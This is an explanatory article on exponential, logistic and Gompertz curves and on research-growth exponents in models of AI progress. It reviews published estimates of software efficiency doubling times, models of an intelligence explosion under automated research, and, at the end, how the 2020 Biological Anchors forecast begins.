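# Exponential and logistic growth curves in models of AI progress: how software doubling times and curve shapes change the conclusions

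## Software efficiency and the growth curves used to model it

Models of AI progress are used to forecast when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or what happens to research and the economy once they do. Nearly all of them include the assumption that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The modeller has to choose a rate for this improvement, for example one doubling of software efficiency every sixteen months, and a curve for it to follow. Some models use a steady exponential, some an S-curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, and some a curve on which the percentage growth rate rises over time.

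Exponential and logistic curves often fit past data about equally well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has extrapolated its measurements exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same kind of data and gets a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's curve keeps steepening. The practical question is which forecasts depend on the choice of curve. Much of the answer follows from a few definitions and simple arithmetic.

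### Efficiency and effective compute

Software efficiency describes how much computation an AI system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it doubles when that amount halves. For example, if training an image classifier to a certain accuracy takes 1,000 units of computation one year and 500 units two years later, software efficiency has doubled, with a doubling time (D) of two years.

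The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute in training, the one-off process of building a model, or in inference, which means running the model afterwards. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured training efficiency because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run. They also briefly checked inference efficiency in image recognition. From very few data points, they found doubling times of 13 and 15 months, close to the 16 months they found for training.

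The difference between training and inference efficiency matters a good deal in models where AI systems do AI research, because inference efficiency determines how many of those systems a given stock of chips can run. Estimates of inference efficiency are scarcer, so modellers tend to start from training figures and adjust them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts with a training doubling time of eight or nine months and shortens it to six to allow for improvements made after the main training run. It then halves the six months to three, on the grounds that better training methods produce more capable AI researchers as well as more of them.

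Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. A developer that triples its computation and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute, so it can train a model that would previously have needed six times its original computation. Hernandez and Brown applied this calculation to the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Physical computation had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They considered this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper because the efficiency figure came from a single image-recognition test, while the largest runs by then included systems that played games and processed language.

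### Constant doubling times

Exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, and it is the only kind of growth with a constant doubling time. If efficiency A starts at 1, then after a time t

A = 2^(t/D)

The doubling time implied by an observed gain is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the gain. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) converts two well-known figures to doublings per year. The first, an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, is 0.75 doublings a year. The second, a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model of a given quality between late 2022 and late 2024, is about 4.1 doublings a year, or one every three months. Lu warns against comparing the two directly, because the second measures cost for one application and the first is an estimate of algorithmic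 progress alone.

Small differences in D compound into very large differences in growth. The table shows ten years of exponential growth at three doubling times from the literature. The first is Hernandez and Brown's. The second is a 2024 estimate by Ho and others, as reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The third is a rounded doubling time based on the sixfold yearly gain that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives as its central estimate.

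| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in ten years | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 7.5 | about 180× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 15 | about 33,000× |
| 4.5 months | 6.3× | 26.7 | about 100 million× |

Halving the doubling time squares the gain, which is why it rises from 180 to 33,000. Growth of exactly sixfold a year means a doubling time of 4.64 months and a ten-year gain of 60 million, so rounding D down to 4.5 months in the last row adds about three quarters to the result. The sixfold figure is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues got estimates from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which family of models they used to work out the value of extra computation.

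The software doubling time also affects how much software matters relative to hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Over ten years, that growth would multiply physical computation by about 10 million. If software efficiency doubled every sixteen months, it would multiply the total by another 180, and a forecaster who got that factor somewhat wrong would not be far off overall. If it doubled every 4.5 months, software would contribute more than hardware.

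### Growth with a ceiling

No one can halve the computation behind a task for ever, so at some point efficiency must stop rising. The standard way to write this down comes from population biology, where a population grows until it fills its habitat. The logistic equation is

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling and g is the initial growth rate, equal to ln(2)/D, or about 0.693/D. When A is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* notes for the biological case. As A approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

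The equation has an exact solution, and it is easiest to find by following 1/A instead of A. The gap between 1/A and 1/K shrinks at the constant rate g. If A starts at 1, that gap starts at 1 − 1/K, and after a time t it has shrunk by the same factor by which an unlimited exponential would have grown. Call that exponential E, so that E = 2^(t/D). Then 1/A = 1/K + (1 − 1/K)/E, and rearranging gives

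A = E / (1 + (E − 1)/K)

A logistic curve is an exponential divided by a correction that stays close to 1 until the exponential approaches the ceiling, K. If K = 1,000, the logistic is at 9.9 when the exponential reaches 10, and at 91 when the exponential reaches 100, a shortfall of 9%. When the exponential reaches 1,000, the logistic is at 500, exactly half. This is the inflection point, where the logistic's absolute growth begins to slow. If the exponential starts at 1 and doubles every sixteen months, the shortfall takes almost nine years to reach 9% and about another four and a half to reach 50%.

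Early data therefore carry very little information about the ceiling. The LessWrong post *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that over any short stretch, a logistic curve looks like an exponential with a slightly reduced growth rate, so finding the ceiling requires detecting a decline in that rate. As the curve rises from a thousandth to a hundredth of its ceiling, the rate falls only from 99.9% to 99% of its initial value. Measurements of software efficiency can disagree several-fold about growth in a single year, so they cannot detect so small a change. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) similarly finds, from time series in many fields, that S-curves often fit past data very well but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

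A ceiling fitted to data from before the inflection point is unreliable. Unbroken exponential growth is also weak evidence that the ceiling is far off, because it shows only that efficiency is still below about a tenth of the ceiling.

The delay caused by a tenfold higher ceiling depends on the doubling time, D. The logistic reaches half its ceiling, K, when the exponential reaches K − 1, which takes about log₂ K doubling times. Multiplying the ceiling by ten therefore adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times. That is a delay of 53 months at D = 16 months and 15 months at D = 4.5 months. A modeller who is unsure of the ceiling by an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten, is thus unsure of the saturation date by about four and a half years in the slow case and little more than a year in the fast one.

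For the same reason, growth can level off sooner under a higher ceiling if the doubling time is short enough. With K = 1,000 and D = 16 months, efficiency reaches half its ceiling after about thirteen years. With K = 1,000,000 and D = 4.5 months, it does so after seven and a half years. Any claim that software progress will or won't saturate within some period therefore needs evidence about both the growth rate and the ceiling.

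### A slowdown in the doublings

The logistic curve puts a limit on efficiency itself, and the growth rate stays nearly unchanged until efficiency is within a factor of ten of that limit. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, the usual way to draw these trends, the curve is a straight line that bends abruptly near the top. Many people who expect progress to slow are probably imagining a slowdown in the logarithm of efficiency instead, in which each doubling takes longer than the one before and the line on the chart curves from early on.

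One simple version lets the growth rate fall in proportion to the number of doublings already used up:

dA/dt = gA(1 − log A/log K)

This is called the Gompertz curve. It is also S-shaped, with the same ceiling as the logistic curve and almost the same initial rate. The comparison below uses K = 1,000.

| Exponential | Months to get there, D = 16 | Months to get there, D = 4.5 | Logistic | Gompertz |
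|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 15 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 106 | 30 | 91 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 159 | 45 | 500 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 213 | 60 | 909 | 162 |

If both S-curves have a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic is more than six times as high as the Gompertz curve by the time the exponential reaches 1,000. At D = 16 months, the logistic takes thirteen years to reach half its ceiling, and the Gompertz curve takes about thirty-one. A forecast therefore has to specify the type of S-curve as well as its ceiling.

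A slowdown would also be noticeable earlier on a Gompertz curve than on a logistic one. When the exponential has reached only 10, the Gompertz curve is already 29% below it, while the logistic is less than 1% below. Past data therefore have some chance of ruling out a gradual slowdown like the Gompertz, but almost no chance of ruling out an abrupt one like the logistic. Forethought's model of automated research uses a gradual limit, in which the returns to research fall by a fixed amount with every doubling and reach zero at the ceiling, so the slowdown depends on how many doublings remain.

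Benchmark scores also follow S-curves, because a score cannot exceed 100% and so flattens as models master the test. This flattening does not imply a ceiling on software efficiency. Ho and colleagues model the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of a model's underlying ability, and combine 38 benchmarks to estimate that ability. Estimated ability rises roughly in a straight line over time. Equal steps on their ability scale correspond to equal multiplications of training compute, so the same progress is exponential when measured in effective compute.

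Growth in software efficiency could also slow even without a limit on ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the size of many measured gains depends on the amount of computation used, and suggests that steady growth in computing budgets, more than a steady flow of discoveries, may have produced the steady efficiency trend. If that is right, a slowdown in spending on chips would also slow the measured growth in efficiency, and a curve with time as its only variable would not predict this.

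### Growth that depends on its own level

To let the percentage growth rate change as efficiency rises, modellers raise A to a power:

dA/dt = kA^p

The power p is the growth exponent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the cases. With p = 0 growth is a straight line, with p = ½ it is quadratic, and with p = 1 it is exponential. For any p above 1 the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. (Ord also analyses laws that are not powers of A, some of which outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity.)

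Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes sixteen months. With p = 1.1, each later doubling is about 7% shorter than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 239 months in total, just under twenty years. By then, an exponential with the same first doubling has reached about 31,000 times its starting level, and a curve with p = 0.9 about 1,500 times. After five years, however, the p = 1.1, exponential and p = 0.9 curves have reached only 18, 13 and 11 times their starting level. Existing measurements of efficiency could hardly distinguish these values, even though the p = 1.1 curve goes to infinity fifteen years later.

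Modellers do not take the infinity literally. Ord compares it to an exponential that turns out to have been the lower part of an S-curve: some limit takes over before the date when the equation reaches infinity, but the equation may describe many orders of magnitude of growth first. A model can therefore have both a p above 1 and a ceiling.

The exponent need not be a guess. Most economic models derive it from a description of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

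dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive it is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way or finding the same things when they work at the same time. With λ = 0.6, a value Forethought uses, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.25, each doubling of efficiency lowers the percentage growth rate by about 16%, unless more researchers make up for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy, one-time gains that AI developers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web.

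With a fixed number of researchers, the law reduces to dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 − β. Because p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Steady exponential progress requires a growing research effort. Trammell and Korinek (2023) show in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that, in the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 1.2, efficiency can double every sixteen months only if research effort doubles about every nineteen. Research effort does seem to have been growing. Hernandez and Brown point out that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think the extra money was probably important for sustaining the pace they measured.

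So software efficiency could have grown exponentially in the past even under a law that implies slowing growth with a constant workforce. Whether the exponential trend continues depends on how the size of the workforce, L, changes.

### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research. The labour available is the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, and that number rises with efficiency. Ord writes it as L = CA, where C is the computation devoted to research. Putting this into the research law gives

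dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is again dA/dt = kA^p, now with p = 1 + λ − β, or equivalently p = 1 + β(r − 1), where r = λ/β. The exponent therefore exceeds 1 exactly when r does. In that case, each doubling of efficiency adds more AI labour than is needed to make the next doubling take the same time, so the next one comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AI workforce keeps growing. Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1.

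Estimates of r vary widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek cite about one third for the economy as a whole and about 5 for semiconductors, the latter assuming that the chip industry gained nothing from research done elsewhere. For AI software, Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which includes both fading and explosive growth.

The derivation assumes that labour is the only input to research and that AI can do all of it, and relaxing either assumption changes p. Researchers also need computation for experiments. Forethought's model makes research depend equally on labour and on experiments, so with fixed chips the contribution of AI labour to p is halved and p = 1 + λ/2 − β. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out and assumes that experimental compute alone drives progress, which lowers p to 1 − β and rules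 out any explosion from software by itself. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, these three versions of the same law give growth exponents of 1.35, 1.05 and 0.75. Each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before in the first version, 3% less in the second and 19% more in the third. Labour and experimental compute have mostly grown together in AI research, so historical efficiency data alone are of little use for choosing between the three versions.

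Tadepalli relaxes the other assumption with a model in which AI can do only some research tasks, the tasks complement one another, and human researchers do the rest. More efficient AI then raises the supply of labour for the automated tasks, but the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. Growth accelerates permanently only if a second ratio, which measures how fast AI takes over the tasks it cannot yet do, is also above 1. Efficiency and capability are separate in this model, and more of one does not make up for a shortage of the other. Ord's derivation assumes full automation, and therefore assumes that the second condition is met.

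These works use the same letters for different quantities. Ord uses r for the growth exponent, which is p in the notation above, while Forethought and Tadepalli use r, with various subscripts, for the returns to research effort. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1. Forethought's median return is 1.2, which together with β = 0.25 makes p = 1.05. If the first doubling takes sixteen months and nothing intervenes, growth at p = 1.05 reaches infinity after about thirty-nine years, but a reader who mistook 1.2 for the growth exponent would get about ten. Forethought also uses p for the combined effect of duplicated effort and labour's share in research, with a median of 0.3. Lu's β is a number of doublings per year and is unrelated to ideas getting harder to find.

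## The sixteen-month doubling time and the estimates that replaced it

The sixteen-month figure comes from image recognition. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet drew wide interest to the field with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, measured how much less computation later networks needed to match those results.

Hernandez and Brown retrained public versions of well-known networks from scratch, with mostly standard settings, and counted the arithmetic operations each one used to match AlexNet's accuracy. To match it, a network had to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. Six of the networks were the most efficient of their time.

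| Network | Year | Fewer passes through the pictures | Less computation per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

A 44-fold gain in seven years is about five and a half doublings, or one roughly every sixteen months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

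The fitted line makes progress look steadier than it does in the table. No model in the comparison was more efficient than GoogLeNet until 2017, when MobileNet and ShuffleNet together raised efficiency almost fivefold. The total gain also depends on the baseline. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the images, although it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that a 62-pass baseline would have cut the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Over seven years, that change lengthens the doubling time only from sixteen months to about seventeen.

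Whether the result applies to other tasks is much less clear. With a harder accuracy target on the same pictures, Hernandez and Brown got a doubling time of 17 months, close to the original 16. But in machine translation, the computation needed for a given quality fell 61-fold in three years, which means efficiency doubled every six months. For the board game Go, the computation needed fell eightfold in one year, though Hernandez and Brown attributed this to one research group refining its own system and treated it as a separate case.

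The method also leaves out the advances that first made an ability feasible, because it can only measure progress once some system has that ability. AlphaGo was the first program to reach its level of play, and Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up an older game-playing method to that level could have taken at least a thousand times as much computation. They therefore thought 44-fold probably underestimated progress in image recognition. Their six points give a doubling time only for one fairly easy task after its first solution. The Biological Anchors forecast of the same year lengthened this doubling time and applied it to AI in general.

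The sixteen-month estimate was consistent with older evidence from other kinds of software. In 2013 Katja Grace compared how much software and hardware had contributed to progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that software's contribution ranged from half of hardware's to about the same. She advised treating these estimates as optimistic because people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

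The longest series came from linear programming, a standard technique for planning problems. Hernandez and Brown used results for 1,892 test problems and found that commercial programs had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held fixed. That compounds to a speed-up of roughly 700,000-fold, compared with 1,500-fold from hardware. The result calls for some caution because the test's designer ran a company that sold one of the programs. Still, the series shows software efficiency growing exponentially for two decades without an obvious slowdown.

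### Estimates for language models

Retraining old systems from scratch is affordable for small image classifiers. For larger systems, researchers have mostly relied on statistics. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation in which a network's performance depends on its year and on the logarithm of its training computation. If each year is worth a and each unit of log computation is worth c, the doubling time in years is

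D = ln 2 × c/a

Their mean estimate was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months. Sixteen months is well inside that interval. A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold gain each year, while 25.4 months means a gain of 40%.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to text. They used a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of training text, to estimate how quickly the size and text needed for a given error had shrunk. Using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, they got a doubling time of about eight months, or a 22,000-fold gain over the period.

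The effects of software and computation are hard to separate in both studies because newer models have usually had better software and more computation at the same time. An equation can attribute some of computation's effect to software, or the reverse, and fit the data almost equally well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten. That would lengthen the doubling time to between ten and twelve months.

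Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two in their 2025 work, which gave the central estimate of sixfold a year. They looked at families of models whose makers used the same methods and data at several sizes. Within such a family, any difference in ability should come from computation alone. They wrote

ability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the value of computation and b is the quality of the software. Across the families k averaged 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a factor of 5.9.

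Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The value of k was 0.18 for the first, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, these modest differences produce annual gains of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the doubling time would be five or six months instead of four and a half. Their estimate of the annual gain rises to about ninefold, with a range from threefold to 40-fold, when they follow the models with the best software for their size instead of the most capable ones.

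*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher estimates for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the smallest amount of training computation with which any model had yet reached a given ability, and finds that this amount fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. A reader objected on LessWrong that a few models drive the result, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for weak software. Later developers could match those models with much less computation because the originals had used it inefficiently. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve, but the higher range may still be the relevant one for estimating how soon a smaller developer can copy a new ability.

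Prices have also fallen fast, but they are a poor measure of software progress. The 280-fold drop mentioned earlier is the AI Index's figure for the price of running a model that matches GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge. Lu divides efficiency, broadly defined, into contributions from chips, low-precision arithmetic, model design, and the systems that keep the chips in use, and a price reflects all of them. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest to train an image classifier cheaply, in which the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years.

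### Gains that grow with computation

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress with a graph of ability against training computation. Better software shifts the curve to the left by some factor. A single doubling time makes sense only if this factor is the same all along the curve. If a new method's advantage widens as computation grows, the measured gain depends on the level of computation chosen for the comparison.

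In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this on small language models with at most about 29 million parameters. They first removed well-known improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed without each one. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computation needed by less than half. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for text before 2017, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

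That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers, the newer design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loose error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. They then extended the curves for both designs to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers gave a gain of 352-fold, a better balance between model size and amount of text gave 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which means a doubling time of around eleven months. At a budget of 10^16 operations, more than a million times smaller, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

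The figure of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation and is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and few people have tried to optimise LSTMs since Transformers took over. The broad pattern is more robust. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by a quarter in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the explained gain, measured in doublings. Their central estimate of that share is 88%. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises an earlier version, which put it at 91% for the larger budgets of 2025.

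Some algebra shows how a gain like this can produce an exponential trend without any new discoveries. Suppose a model's error, above its unavoidable minimum, falls in proportion to C^(−x) under the old method and C^(−y) under the new one, where C is training computation and y is larger than x. To match the new method, the old one needs more computation by a factor

f(C) ∝ C^(y/x − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of Transformers, each trained on the period's growing budgets, gains about 63% a year on an LSTM. Budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, so the exponent in f must be about 0.35. A gain of 63% a year is a doubling every seventeen months, and in this example all of it comes from using one method at a larger scale. If budgets only doubled each year, the gain would fall to 27% a year and the doubling time would be almost three years, while constant budgets would produce no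 gain.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. The Transformers in this example use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. In every year their efficiency is double that of ordinary Transformers, so their advantage is constant by that baseline but grows exponentially when measured against LSTMs. A forecaster who extends the exponential curve is predicting that models will keep pulling away from LSTMs, which have fallen out of use.

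Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks it matters little for AI companies' measurements, which probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

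In this example the doubling time rises from about seven months to nine. This correction is far smaller than the one for the LSTM baseline, which covered eleven years of growing budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise treats scale-dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past software progress. The correction still matters for estimates of the returns to research effort, r, some of which are close to the threshold of 1.

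A more direct approach is to keep training compute fixed and vary everything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold, coincidentally the same as in Hernandez and Brown's experiment. Over six years, that means efficiency doubled every thirteen months.

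Growing budgets cannot have inflated this number, but it may be inaccurate for other reasons. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones. They also think that better model designs have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small-scale experiment cannot measure. Their public recipes also leave out anything the leading companies have kept secret.

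### Software's share of recent progress

The companies have begun to publish a little about this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of their training computation have typically been too high.

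If budgets grew more slowly than outsiders believed, growing budgets explain less of the progress. The disclosure also affects the estimates above, because MIRI's post and Ho and colleagues both rely on outside figures for training computation. If a model used a third of the assumed computation, its software is three times as efficient as the calculation implies. If such errors affect only the newest models in a two-year series, the true annual gain is about 1.7 times the published one. If outsiders overestimated the computation for old and new models by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same.

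Much of the recent progress has also come after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On Anthropic's version of an index that uses Ho and colleagues' method, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

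Software efficiency therefore improved a great deal between GPT-4o and o3 when measured by the index, but not when measured by loss. This probably accounts for some of the gap between the eight-month estimate, which uses prediction error and ends in 2023, and the shorter doubling times from later benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Those models are also considerably more expensive to run, which training efficiency does not measure, so inference efficiency fell while training efficiency rose.

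Software progress also depends on hardware because researchers need computation for experiments. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. METR had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI systems. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research computation to make use of that help, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. So even an estimate at constant training scale, such as Patel and Han's, comes from a period when research budgets were growing.

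### Whether the rate has been constant

The longest doubling time in the table is eight times the shortest. Where a source gives only the annual gain or only the doubling time, the other is calculated from it.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, statistical estimate | 2.5× (1.4–10) | 9 months |
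| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, from experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Easy tests at a small fixed budget, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, most capable models | 6× (1–50) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at a given ability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

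The later estimates in the table are mostly higher, but they also cover different tasks, larger models and more stages of training, so they don't establish that progress has accelerated. Patel and Han's data run to 2025 and give a slower rate than a study that ends in 2023. Testing whether the rate itself has changed requires following a single measure over time.

Ho and colleagues did this with their ability scale and found a break in April 2024, after which the most capable models improved 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold increase they had chosen as the threshold for an acceleration. The result is suggestive at best, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, although METR's time horizons appear to have started growing faster at around the same time. The scale measures ability, which also depends on computation,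 so a faster rise does not necessarily mean that software efficiency was growing faster.

A much larger break appears in the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

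Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating, but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide up text during that period. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it succeeded, two years of research and a backlog of unused computation took effect at almost the same time.

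If gw is right, the first line is too flat and the second too steep to represent the underlying research. A new method affects measurements like these only when someone trains a model with it, so steady research can look like a long pause followed by a jump. A similar delay may explain the gap between 2014 and 2017 in Hernandez and Brown's table. Gundlach and colleagues think the jumps are real. In their reconstruction, the move from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounted for 72% of the gain, counted in doublings, and the years around it brought mostly small refinements.

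Progress on a particular task could still have a constant rate, and the linear programming series comes close to one. For AI as a whole, a rate that varies with the task, the scale and the stage of training fits the data at least as well as a constant rate. A modeller who expects training budgets to stop growing has reason to start from a doubling time near Patel and Han's thirteen months, or perhaps a longer one if research budgets stop growing too. If budgets keep growing, five to eight months is easier to defend, but part of that pace depends on growth in computation, so the model should let software progress slow when that growth slows.

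AI companies have better data. Davidson asks them to publish how each year's methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would directly separate the effects of software and scale. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

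## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. The report became the standard model for such forecasts for several years. People call it Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors, because Cotra estimated how much computation advanced AI would need by analogy with the human brain and evolution. For software progress, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month doubling time, lengthened it, and capped the total improvement. In the post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that the numerical estimates were "very much in flux".

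### How the model works

Cotra asked in which year a developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative model. As Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report, this means a model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has three parts:

- R, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020
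- S, software efficiency relative to 2020, which reduces the requirement to R/S
- the operations a developer can afford, which is the number of operations per dollar multiplied by the dollars someone will spend on one training run

Training becomes affordable when

operations per dollar × dollars ≥ R/S

R is very uncertain, so Cotra used a probability distribution for it. The probability for a given year is the share of that distribution that satisfies the inequality.

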